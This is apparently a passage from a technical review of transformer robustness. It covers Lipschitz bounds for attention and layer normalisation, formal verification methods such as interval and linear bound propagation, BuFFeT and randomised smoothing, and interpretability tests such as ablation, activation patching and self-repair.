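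Normalisation also has its own Lipschitz constant, which can be large because the operation divides by the spread of the entries. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) bounds it by the largest learned scale divided by √τ, where τ is the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a scale of 1 and τ = 0.00001, a common choice, the bound is about 316. For example, layer normalisation turns the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) into zeros because it subtracts the mean. If an attacker adds 0.01 to the first entry, the output becomes roughly (1.40, −0.47, −0.47, −0.47), a change about 160 times as large as the attacker's.

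When the entries vary widely, the same division shrinks changes instead. Whether it shrinks or enlarges a change depends on what all the earlier layers have added to the stream. An analyst who cannot prove that the entries always vary has to assume the factor of 316.

### From one layer to the whole model

If one function magnifies changes by at most 3 and the next by at most 5, the two together magnify them by at most 15. Kim and colleagues state the general rule: the constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their constants. A layer that adds its output to the residual stream counts as 1 plus its own constant, because the original change also stays in the stream. For a block that normalises before each layer, Emadi obtains

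L_block ≤ (1 + L_N L_attn)(1 + L_N L_ffn)

where the three constants on the right belong to normalisation, attention and the feed-forward layer. Even if attention and the feed-forward layer each had a constant of 1, a normalisation constant of 316 would give about 100,000 per block and 10^60 for 12 blocks. This guarantee is valid and useless. Training a model to keep the product small helps less than one might hope: the 145-million-parameter transformer that Newhouse, Hess and Cesista (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained in this way matched an ordinary model's accuracy only when its bound reached 10^264.

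The product is so large because it covers the worst case, in which the change that one layer magnifies most comes out as the change that the next layer magnifies most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first entry of a two-entry vector by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product rule gives 100. But together the two layers leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

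Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, estimated how much the product of the matrices' Lipschitz constants overstates the true constant of the whole network. Their estimate is for networks of matrices and simple non-linear functions, in which each matrix stretches one direction far more than the rest. If these directions are random, each non-linear step increases the overstatement by a factor of about π. With five matrices and four non-linear steps, the product is about 100 times too large.

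Trained networks are not random, however, and *MSign* (2026), a paper on unstable training, reports that alignment between successive layers tends to increase during training. It also proves that if every layer stretches some direction by at least M, and alignment (on a scale up to 1) is at least a, the total stretch grows exponentially with depth whenever aM exceeds 1. Dividing the product bound by a typical misalignment factor would therefore no longer give a guarantee. Alignment also seems to affect robustness to attack, since *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that penalising it during training made compressible networks more robust.

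*Chaos in reason* (2026) followed small changes to one token's vector through a language model. The changes grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle and shrank in the last layers. The product rule cannot reproduce this pattern, because every factor is at least 1, so the bound can never fall. But these changes were sampled around a token, and an attacker would look for the direction in which a change grows most.

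The pattern also differs between models. *No Free Swap* (2026) measured the norm of each layer's residual Jacobian in two 24-layer decoders. In GPT-2 Medium, the average norm fell from 1.82 in the second layer to 0.75 in the twenty-first. In Pythia-410M, it was lowest in the middle layers, at 1.05 to 1.53, and reached 12.3 towards the end. The two models represent position differently and were trained differently, so the comparison does not show which difference is responsible.

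The analysis so far assumes exact arithmetic. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) found that changes of size 0.1 grew by different amounts depending on their direction, as the Jacobian predicts, while changes of size 10^−10 grew by enormous factors in almost any direction. The paper attributes this to rounding errors, which later layers amplify. A growth factor measured with such tiny changes therefore partly depends on the number format, and a proof about the exact function does not necessarily hold for the program that computes it.

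### Bounds that use the attention weights

The bound of Castin and colleagues depends only on the weight matrices, the token size and the length of the input. An analyst who also knows where a head attends can do better. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, proved that the local constant of a head is at most

‖W_V‖ ( ‖P‖ + 2 ‖X‖² ‖A‖ max g(p) ), with g(p) = p₁ (1 − p₁ + p₂)

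X is the matrix of token vectors, P is the matrix of attention weights, p is one row of P, and p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights in that row. The function g is an upper bound on how strongly the softmax can react. For the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the bound is 0.39, close to the exact value of 0.37. It peaks at 0.5, when two tokens share all the weight equally, and is close to zero when one token has nearly all the weight or when the weight is spread evenly over many tokens.

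This bound can in theory grow faster with n than the one by Castin and colleagues, but it was tighter across the heads and layers of a large vision transformer that Yudin and colleagues tested on 5,000 photographs with 196 patches each. They also penalised g while training a smaller vision transformer, which lowered the model's measured local constant. Security improved only modestly. With one version of the penalty, accuracy under a strong set of attacks rose from 2.1% to 3.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.1% to 88.8%.

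Such a bound holds only at the input whose attention weights it uses. The weights elsewhere in a region are unknown, so Emadi has to replace the factor that depends on them with its maximum to cover the whole region.

Emadi also measures change differently, by the most affected token instead of the total over all tokens. The √n then disappears from the bound, though converting the result back to a total can cost a factor of √n. In Emadi's analysis the sensitivity of the softmax is exactly

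θ(p) = 4 max p(S) (1 − p(S))

where S is any group of tokens and p(S) is their combined weight. The value is 1 if some group holds exactly half the weight. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens therefore has the maximum sensitivity here, whereas g is only 0.001. Both results are correct. Emadi lets every score change by the same small amount, so an attacker can raise half of them and lower the other half, while Yudin and colleagues limit the total change across all scores. Someone who can alter the whole context is closer to the first case, and someone who can slip in only a few words is closer to the second.

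Emadi tested whether heads become less sensitive as they learn to focus, using three training runs of a 774-million-parameter language model. The average largest weight in a row rose from 0.01 to 0.17, but θ stayed above 0.99 for at least half of the sampled rows in every layer examined. A minority of rows with one dominant token became much less sensitive. The runs covered only the first 2,000 training steps, so a fully trained model may differ.

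These newer bounds apply to single layers, and Emadi stresses that a limit on each layer does not by itself limit the sensitivity of a deep model. An earlier version of the paper included a theorem on how sensitivity scales with depth. Emadi withdrew the theorem after a colleague found a counterexample and reviewers found an error in the derivation.

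## What can be proved about a transformer's robustness?

To prove something about a whole model, an analyst can give up on a single growth factor and instead work out, layer by layer, which values each number in the model can take. The property to prove is the one defined earlier: the label stays the same however the attacker moves certain word vectors by at most ε. For a classifier with two labels, Shi and colleagues ask for the smallest lead that the correct label's score y_c can have over the other score, y_o:

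δ(ε) = min [ y_c(X′) − y_o(X′) ] over all permitted X′

If δ(ε) is positive, the property holds. Computing δ(ε) exactly is NP-hard even for a simple feed-forward network, so practical verifiers compute a lower bound instead. A positive bound proves the property, but a negative one is inconclusive because either an attack exists or the bound is too loose. The verifier repeats the test with larger and smaller ε to find the certified radius, which can be much smaller than the true radius but never larger.

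### Ranges of values

The simplest verifier, interval bound propagation, gives every number in the model a lower and an upper limit and computes each layer's limits from those of the layer before. In the earlier two-token example, an attacker who can raise one score s from 0 to at most 0.5 can raise the output to at most 0.9. The exponential of s lies between 1 and 1.649. The softmax divides this exponential by itself plus 1, a total between 2 and 2.649. The verifier divides the largest numerator by the smallest total, which gives an attention weight of 0.824 and an upper limit of 9.0 on the output, ten times the true maximum.

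Combining these two values is a mistake because they cannot occur together. When the numerator is 1.649, the total is 2.649. For one softmax, this is easy to fix by writing the weight as 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Then s appears only once, the weight's upper limit is 0.622, and interval arithmetic gives the exact answer of 0.9.

The remedy fails across layers because nearly everything depends on the same input. Suppose a layer cancels half of what is in the residual stream, so that x becomes x − 0.5x. If x lies between −1 and 1, the result lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated and gives −1.5 to 1.5, a range three times too wide. After twelve such layers, the computed range is about 530,000 times too wide.

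### Lines and planes

Linear bounds avoid much of this loss. For each number z in the model, the verifier keeps two linear functions of the input x, one below z and one above it:

a·x + b ≤ z ≤ a′·x + b′

In the last example, both functions equal 0.5x after one layer, and they are still exact after twelve. The verifier converts them to numbers only to compute a limit. The smallest value of a·x + b within distance ε of the clean input x₀ is a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖.

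Multiplication by trained weights keeps these functions linear. At every non-linear step, the verifier bounds the true curve with one straight line above it and one below. For a ReLU neuron whose input may have either sign, Shi and colleagues draw the upper line through the two end points and use either 0 or x as the lower line. The exponential curves upwards, so the line through its end points lies above it and any tangent lies below. They choose a tangent that stays positive over the whole range, because the softmax divides by a sum of exponentials, and a lower bound of zero on that sum would allow an infinite result.

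The products in attention need planes, because both factors vary. Let q lie between q_L and q_U, and k between k_L and k_U. Neither q − q_L nor k_U − k can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying it out gives an upper plane:

qk ≤ k_U q + q_L k − q_L k_U

The same argument for q_U − q and k − k_L gives another:

qk ≤ k_L q + q_U k − q_U k_L

If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, the planes are q − k + 1 and −q + k + 1. At the corners of this region they take these values:

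| q | k | True product | q − k + 1 | −q + k + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |

Each plane matches the true surface at three corners and is too high by 4 at the fourth. Shi and colleagues measured tightness by the volume between the plane and the true surface. By that measure the two planes are equally good and no other plane is better, so they used the first one throughout. They handled division by bounding 1/y first and then multiplying.

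The errors add up because there are so many products. Each query in their main models has 64 entries, so for a 32-token sentence, one head computes 32 × 32 × 64 = 65,536 products for the scores alone, and each product needs its own planes.

### Two directions of calculation

A verifier can carry linear bounds through the model in either direction. In a forward pass, it expresses each layer's bounds in terms of the input before going to the next layer. In a backward pass, it writes the quantity of interest, such as the final lead, as a linear function of the previous layer and keeps substituting until it reaches the input. The backward pass tends to give tighter bounds because positive and negative coefficients can cancel during substitution, whereas in the forward pass the gap between the upper and lower bounds grows with the absolute values of the weights.

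The backward pass takes a lot of computation because cross-position dependency forces the verifier to keep coefficients for every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues therefore use forward passes through attention and backward passes everywhere else, stopping each backward pass at the nearest attention layer. For a sentence of n tokens, this cuts the number of coefficient matrices by a factor of about n. On small models trained on Yelp reviews, using backward passes throughout took 140 seconds and certified an average radius of 0.947. The combined method took 26 seconds and certified 0.946. Using forward passes throughout took 12 seconds, but the radius fell to 0.599.

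### What the bounds certified

For their main experiment, Shi and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers with one, two and three layers. They took ten correctly classified sentences of at most 32 tokens, let the attacker change one word, and averaged the certified radius over the sentences and over the choice of word. For comparison they went through the whole vocabulary to find the nearest word that would change the label. Its distance is an upper bound on the true radius. These are the results for Yelp, with ordinary Euclidean distance:

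| Layers | Radius from intervals | Radius from linear bounds | Distance to nearest word that changes the label | Linear radius as share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |

Adding a second layer shrank the radius from interval bounds about 1,400-fold, and adding a third shrank it another 310-fold. The radius from linear bounds shrank far less, but still by more than half with each added layer. The distance to the nearest harmful word hardly changed, which suggests that the proofs got weaker but the models did not. This is not conclusive, because a vector that belongs to no word might change the label at a much shorter distance, and the vocabulary search would miss it. On shorter movie-review texts from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the shares were higher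 (69%, 50% and 29%).

Even loose bounds can indicate which words matter. Shi and colleagues ranked the words in 100 SST sentences by certified radius, relative to the length of each word's vector, and compared the ranking with human sentiment labels. The words with the largest radii, which should matter least, were on average 0.01 points from neutral on a five-point scale. The words ranked least important using gradients were on average 0.40 points from neutral, so that method sometimes gave low rankings to words with a clear sentiment.

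All the models in the table use a simplified layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Restoring the division in the one-layer Yelp model cut the certified radius from 48% of the distance to the nearest harmful word to 0.13%. Accuracy barely differed (91.7% with the division, 91.5% without). The division is again the cause, because the lower bound on the standard deviation comes close to zero once the attacker's range is wide enough for many entries to fall on either side of the mean. The simplification has little downside for someone who is training a new classifier and wants to prove things about it, but the table gives no guarantee for existing models with standard normalisation.

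### Mixing the two planes

Liu and colleagues found a way to use both planes. Their method, BuFFeT (May 2026), bounds each product by a mixture:

(1 − α) × first plane + α × second plane, with α between 0 and 1

Since the product lies below both planes, it also lies below every mixture of them. For q and k between −1 and 1, the mixture is (1 − 2α)(q − k) + 1. At α = ½ it is the constant 1, the same upper limit that interval arithmetic gives. Every mixture leaves the same volume between itself and the product's surface, so volume can't be used to choose among them. The best choice depends on how the bound combines with the layers that follow.

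Taking the lower of the two planes at each point would be tighter still, but the result has a crease and is no longer linear, and the number of cases would grow exponentially as the verifier carried it through later layers. Liu and colleagues write the lower of the two as

first − ReLU(first − second)

and then replace the ReLU by a line αx below it, which gives exactly the mixture above. This lets them borrow techniques that researchers had already developed for ReLU networks. A fast version of BuFFeT sets each α to 0 or 1 by a simple rule. A slower version adjusts all of them by gradient descent, much as in training, until the lower bound on the correct label's lead becomes positive. A poor choice of α can make the verifier fail to find a proof, but it cannot produce a false one.

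The team tested five models for each of the two datasets: classifiers with one, two, three and six layers, and TinyBERT, a four-layer compressed version of BERT. Each of the ten models had 140 tasks, for a total of 1,400. For one-layer models, BuFFeT certified about the same radius as the method of Shi and colleagues. At six layers, the fast version certified a radius up to 1.8 times as large, and the slow version up to 3.6 times. For TinyBERT, the best result was about 2.7 times as large. These are the best cases, not averages, though the slow version did worse than the older method in only one observed case. The slow version also takes much longer, averaging 974 seconds per task on six-layer SST models, compared with 11.

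A 3.6-fold gain roughly offsets the loss from adding one or two layers. In the Yelp experiments of Shi and colleagues, the certified radius, measured as in BuFFeT's tests by the sum of the absolute changes, fell 3.5-fold from one layer to two and 1.8-fold from two to three. So BuFFeT makes somewhat deeper models tractable, but the certified radius still shrinks with depth. Its tests cover only encoders with the simplified normalisation, and change only one word at a time.

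Liu and colleagues point out another limitation of most of this research. The proofs cover a region of vectors around a word, and that region may contain few or no meaningful words. A small certified radius may therefore rule out no attacks by someone who can only type text.

### Proofs about where a head attends

Verifiers can also prove properties of a model's internal components. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues ask whether an attention head keeps the same most-attended token when every token vector may change slightly. They represent the permitted values of each query and key as polynomials in shared variables that range from −1 to 1. The product of two polynomials is also a polynomial, so multiplying query and key needs no planes and adds no error. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so a token always receives the most attention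 if its score always exceeds the others.

For other properties, the method uses the fact that attention weights sum to one. Suppose three weights lie between 0.45 and 0.7, between 0.25 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. The third is at least 0.2, so the first two sum to at most 0.8. Since the first is at least 0.45, the second is at most 0.35, and the first is always larger. Without the sum constraint, the ranges would allow the second to be 0.5 while the first was 0.45.

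The clearest application concerns two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, 0.10 and 0.1. The researchers who described the circuit for the gift task had labelled both as duplicate-token heads, meaning that at the second mention of a name they attend to the first. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 60 sentences with a repeated name and allowed each entry of every token vector to change by up to a given radius:

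| Head | Sentences with the expected attention, unaltered | Certified at radius 0.0005 | At 0.001 | At 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

Inspecting single inputs reveals part of this gap, because head 0.1 already behaves differently in 24 of the unaltered sentences, although the paper describes the gap as invisible to such inspection. Inspection alone would not have revealed how much larger the gap is at radius 0.0005. A failed certificate does not prove that the head's attention would shift, so some of the gap could come from loose bounds. Loose bounds are probably a minor factor, because in a broader test on the same layer at radius 0.001, the method certified 70.2% of cases, slightly less than the 72.7% that an attack failed to change.

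The radii are very small. In BERT-tiny, a two-layer version of BERT, the closest two tokens in the vocabulary differ by 0.030 in at least one entry, which is 30 times the radius of 0.001. To cover actual rewording, Zhang and colleagues also tested regions that each contain five paraphrases and everything between them. In BERT-tiny's first layer, one head kept its most-attended token in 43% to 57% of cases and the other in 0% to 57%, depending on the set of paraphrases.

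Stable attention does not guarantee a robust model. In a toy model with 1,218 parameters, ablating either of two heads did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs. The head with the more stable attention was less useful under attack, because the task required attention to follow the content. Over 20 training runs, accuracy under attack averaged 84.5% when the more stable head was removed, compared with 78.5% when gradients determined which head to remove.

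### When "certified" rests on samples

Beyond the first layer, the polynomials become too large to handle. Zhang and colleagues therefore approximate all the earlier layers together by their Jacobian at the clean input and add an error term for how far the true function may differ from it. This let them analyze GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters. In its second layer, at radius 0.0005, they certified that the most-attended token would not change in 41.1% of cases, while an attack failed to change it in 90.9%. The calculation took about 45 minutes per text sample, and the 384 cases came from only three samples. At radius 0.001, the certified rate fell to 13.5%.

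The approach was also used to certify that GPT-2 Small's most likely next token stays the same. This succeeded for 98% of 50 samples at a radius of 0.0005, 92% at 0.001 and 40% at 0.002.

Both results depend on the error term, and a valid proof would need its largest value in the region. Zhang and colleagues could not compute this maximum tightly, so they evaluated the Jacobian at 30 points and used the largest deviation they found. For GPT-2's next token, they also sampled 20 altered inputs to estimate how far the final vector can move, which limits the scores of tokens outside the top 20. They multiplied this estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, an attack changed two predictions that the method had certified. After they raised the factor to 2, the attack found no more violations, but the certified rate at the largest radius fell from 54% to 40%.

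This procedure makes the certificate only as trustworthy as the attack that set the factor, and the paper provides evidence that the attack can miss things. On a small model with only eight input numbers, the team checked all 256 corners of the permitted region. In one of 24 cases, this exact check found a change that the attack had missed and that altered the head's most-attended token.

A fully proved error term exists, but it multiplies the Lipschitz constants of all the layers. In a four-layer toy model, the sampled estimate with its safety factor was never more than 1.33% of the proved one. A smaller error term is less cautious, so this result is evidence against sampling being conservative, although Zhang and colleagues take it as confirmation that it is. The proved term might well be far too pessimistic, but then the true value lies at some unknown point between the two.

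Some of the published rates are also impossible for valid certificates. Every certified case must survive every attack within the region, so the certified rate cannot exceed the rate at which cases survive an attack. In the last layer of the four-layer model, the paper reports 85% certified but only 80% surviving. For the first layer of GPT-2 Small, a case survives if a chosen token keeps at least a fifth of the attention. At radius 0.005, the method certified 85.4% of cases, but only 44.8% survived the attack. The paper explains that the attack succeeded in cases the method had certified, which would mean those certificates were wrong. The first-layer calculation does not use the sampled error term, so the error must have another source, perhaps the code or how the two methods counted cases.

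The comparison of heads 0.10 and 0.1 uses a different calculation that has no such contradiction, so it remains the most credible of the GPT-2 results. For the deeper layers and the next token, "certified" means that a strong test found no counterexample and left some margin. This is useful evidence, but it does not guarantee the result for every input in the region.

### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can support a real guarantee if the quantity to estimate is an average instead of a maximum. Randomised smoothing works this way. It treats the model as a black box, adds random noise to many copies of the input, and returns the label that the model gives most often. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the model gives the winning label with probability at least p, where p is more than ½. The majority label then stays the same for every change shorter than

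r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The reason is that a small shift of the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The two clouds overlap so much that no function whatsoever, transformer or not, can give them very different proportions of labels.

If σ = 0.25 and 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62. With 100,000 unanimous copies, p is at least 0.9999 and the radius grows to 0.95. The chance of error is at most 0.1%, a limit set before sampling. No such limit exists for the largest deviation among 30 sampled points, because the samples can miss a narrow peak that would hardly affect an average such as p.

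The formula does not include depth, attention or normalisation, so the method has no built-in limit on model size. However, the guarantee covers the majority vote, not the original model. Each answer requires thousands of runs, and the model has to recognise inputs under heavy noise. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a total length of about 97, roughly 100 times the radius that 100,000 copies can certify. Most models need special training or a separate denoising step to cope with this.

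For text, a radius in vector space has the same drawback as before. An analyst can instead delete or replace words at random and use a different formula to derive a guarantee for a number of changed words. A majority vote on a chatbot's open-ended answers would make sense only after sorting them into a few categories, such as compliance and refusal. Smoothing also bypasses the interdependence of layers without explaining it, so a small certified radius doesn't show which part of the model is responsible.

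### Limits on any verifier

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether an algorithm can always determine if a given transformer encoder accepts at least one input. Many security questions reduce to this basic problem. For example, checking that a filter never accepts a message with a forbidden pattern means determining whether any input contains the pattern and gets through.

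The problem is provably undecidable for one class of encoders, which means that no program can answer it correctly in every case. These encoders accept inputs of any length, compute with unlimited precision, and put all their attention on the highest-scoring positions. The proof translates tiling puzzles into encoders. Each puzzle asks whether tiles can cover a region so that neighbours match, and no program can solve every puzzle of the type used. The result still holds if the precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

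Real models compute with a fixed number of bits, which makes the problem decidable, but it remains extremely hard. Sälzer and colleagues show that it is NEXPTIME-hard for encoders with fixed-width arithmetic and arbitrary position vectors. NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. NEXPTIME-hardness rules out a fast general algorithm, whereas NP-hardness does so only under the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP. If the input length is also capped, the problem becomes NP-complete when the cap is written as a row of marks, and NEXPTIME-complete when it is written in binary, because a few binary digits can represent an enormous length.

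These theorems concern programs that must give the right answer for every encoder in a class, including encoders built to represent a difficult puzzle. A particular trained model may be much easier to analyze. Checking robustness for one sentence is also a narrower problem than asking whether any acceptable input exists, because the length is fixed and the region is small. The region can still be far too large to search exhaustively, since a word vector with 256 entries of 32 bits each has 2^8192 possible values. But a verifier does not have to search, and it is allowed to leave some cases undecided. Sälzer and colleagues note that their undecidability result does not rule out such incomplete methods, which include all the linear bounds above. The bounds of Shi and colleagues gave a positive radius for every model in their main experiments, although the exact problem is NP-hard.

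The theorems rule out a tool that can always decide any security property of any transformer correctly and quickly. They leave open whether a particular chatbot can be verified, and they do not explain why the certified radius falls with depth in small sentiment classifiers. The radius falls because each non-linear step adds slack to the bounds, which better bounding methods or a different design might reduce.

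### The largest models so far

The size of the largest transformer verified by working through its layers depends on how strictly one defines a proof. Liu and colleagues have the strictest results about a model's final answer. For TinyBERT and for classifiers with six layers, they prove that the sentiment label stays the same when one word's vector moves slightly, but their proofs require the simplified normalisation. Zhang and colleagues have bounds that do not rely on sampling for GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, but these bounds cover only which token receives the most attention in the first layer.

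The same team has verified the next token for the whole of GPT-2 Small, if one accepts sampled error terms, and they know of no earlier end-to-end verification at that size. The largest model they have worked on is GPT-2 Medium, but they verified only where heads in its second layer attend, in texts of eight tokens. gpt-oss-120b has about 330 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Medium. None of these results covers the properties that would matter most for a chatbot, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request however an attacker words it.

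## Do tests on single components show which one is responsible?

Researchers can still test a model that is too large to verify. They pick one component, such as an attention head or a feed-forward layer, and either observe it or disturb it to see how the answer changes. The four common tests measure different things, so they often give different results about which component is responsible.

### What each test measures

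| Test | What the researcher does | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reading attention weights | Looks up how much weight a head gives each token | Which positions the head draws on |
| Gradient | Calculates how fast the answer's score changes with the component's output | The effect of a tiny change to the component |
| Ablation | Replaces the component's output with zeros, an average, or its output on unrelated text | The effect of losing what the component contributed |
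| Activation replacement | Replaces the component's output with its output on a chosen second input | Whether the component carries the difference between the two inputs |

Reading attention weights cannot by itself establish cause, because the researcher changes nothing. Activation replacement is the most specific causal test. Suppose a model places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the Colosseum in Rome. If copying one layer's output from the Colosseum sentence into the Eiffel Tower sentence makes "Rome" more likely, that output carries information about the landmark, though other layers may carry the same information.

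Later components may react to any such change, so a researcher can measure its effect with or without their reactions. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define three quantities:

total effect = Y(z′, m′) − Y(z, m)

direct effect = Y(z′, m) − Y(z, m)

indirect effect = Y(z, m′) − Y(z, m)

Y is the answer's score, z is the component's original output and z′ is its replacement. The other components' outputs are m in the original run and m′ after the replacement changes them. Ablation measures the total effect. The direct effect is easy to calculate because every component adds its output to the residual stream. Multiplying that output by the output matrix, with the final normalisation scale held fixed, gives the amount that the component itself adds to a token's logit.

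In a toy model from the paper, the answer's score is x plus the output of a backup, which stays at 0 while x is intact and supplies the missing amount otherwise. If x starts at 1 and is set to 0, the backup's output rises from 0 to 1, so the score stays at 1. The direct effect is −1 and the indirect effect is +1, so the total effect is 0.

Ablation also gives an effect of 0 in a second toy model, where a later component always subtracts x, so x never affects the score. A researcher who sees no effect therefore cannot tell whether the component has a backup or its contribution never reaches the output.

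### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found both patterns in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts that test factual recall, such as the name of the baseball player Honus Wagner followed by "professionally plays the sport of". They ablated each attention and feed-forward layer in turn by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's top answer.

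For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less harm than losing its direct effect alone would predict, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers that depend on the missing output. When the team ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

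Late feed-forward layers, which often lower the score of the top answer, also compensated by lowering it less once an attention layer had stopped promoting that answer. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The size of the direct effect was most closely related to the compensation at layer 23, where it accounted for 92% of the variance. Attention layers contributed more of the compensation after early ablations, but by layer 23 nearly all of it came from feed-forward layers.

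The earliest layers showed the opposite discrepancy. They had almost no direct effect on the answer, but ablating them did a lot of damage because later layers use their output. Ranking layers by direct effect would therefore miss the early ones, and ranking them by ablation would underrate the middle ones.

Earlier researchers had suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They tentatively suggest that training itself occasionally breaks a component and so favours networks that can cope. They tested only one model and one kind of prompt, and ablating a whole layer is a large intervention.

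### Removing a single head

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tried smaller interventions on ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on a million tokens from its training data and replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on unrelated text. They then calculated

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

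where the logit is that of the correct next token. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to this logit. Its replacement contributes almost nothing, so the direct effect changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means that the rest of the model has restored 0.3 of the lost 0.5. An engineer who relied on ablation alone would put the head's contribution at 0.2.

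Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the model's prediction even improved when the head was removed. One head in Pythia-410M had a substantial direct effect, but its contribution on a token had no clear relation to the effect of removing it.

Some of this repair requires no backup component at all. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If S is the scale before removal and S′ the scale after it,

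change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

With an original logit of 15 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, removing the example's head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale can therefore produce nearly all of the apparent repair, even if no other component reacts.

The result depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. The normalisation scale fell on 91% of these tokens when they substituted the head's outputs from other text, on 99% when they used an average output, and on all of them when they used zeros. For another head in the model's last layer, using zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit, although the head had been contributing positively. The model's last attention and feed-forward layers run in parallel,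 so no component comes after the head and normalisation must be the cause. Across models, Rushing and Nanda attribute around 30% to normalisation, but they describe this in one place as a share of the direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair, and they treat the figure only as a rough indication.

Individual neurons in the feed-forward layers can also compensate for a removed head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head removes the subtraction too, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each feed-forward layer, the most active repairing neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved vary by prompt, so an analyst cannot list the backups once and add them to the circuit. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the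 ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest.

Rushing and Nanda argue that this is a limited problem for research on circuits, which only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components matter far more than the rest, they say, so these would still stand out even if tests understated their effect. That seems reasonable for typical behaviour, but less so for the unusual inputs that an attacker looks for.

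Self-repair also protects a model less reliably against attacks than against ablations. An ablation removes a head's output, but the head's backups still receive the original text. An attacker who changes the text also changes what the backups receive, and may disable them along with the head. Damage to stored weights is closer to an ablation because it can be confined to one component, but a corrupted head may produce a very large output instead of none.

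Rushing and Nanda now suspect that many cases of self-repair are side effects of putting a model into a state that no input could produce, though they at first assumed that self-repair served a purpose. They also found informally that induction heads do not seem to be repaired.

### Two interchangeable heads

Single ablations fail completely when two components can each do the whole job. Suppose heads A and B both detect the same pattern and a later layer needs only one of them:

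y = min(1, A + B)

On an input with the pattern, A and B are both 1, so y is also 1. On a second input, without the pattern, all three are 0.

| Test | Value of y before | Value of y after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 1 | 1 |
| Remove B | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 1 | 0 |
| Copy A alone into the run on the second input | 0 | 1 |
| Copy B alone into the run on the second input | 0 | 1 |

The gradient at the original input is zero for both heads, because a small decrease in either still leaves their sum above 1. Only the copying tests show that each head is sufficient on its own. If the later layer needed both heads, the copying tests would miss them, because copying one head would change nothing, while removing either would destroy the result. Running both removal and copying tests covers these two cases, but not every possible interaction.

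Testing pairs would also find A and B, but the number of tests grows quickly. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and the 2,304 query heads in gpt-oss-120b form about 2.65 million. If three heads are interchangeable, removing any two still has no effect, so the researcher has to test triples, of which gpt-oss-120b has about 2 billion. These counts are for a single input and leave out the feed-forward layers. Shapley values, which average a head's effect over many combinations of other heads, would give A and B half the credit each, but calculating them exactly requires testing every combination.

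Real models have backups of this kind. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for the gift task, researchers originally distinguished heads that copy the recipient's name from backup heads that take over after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda report that the backups sometimes also copy names on ordinary text, without any ablation. Components with the same role can still differ in robustness, as the two duplicate-token heads in that circuit did.

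### Can attention weights explain an answer?

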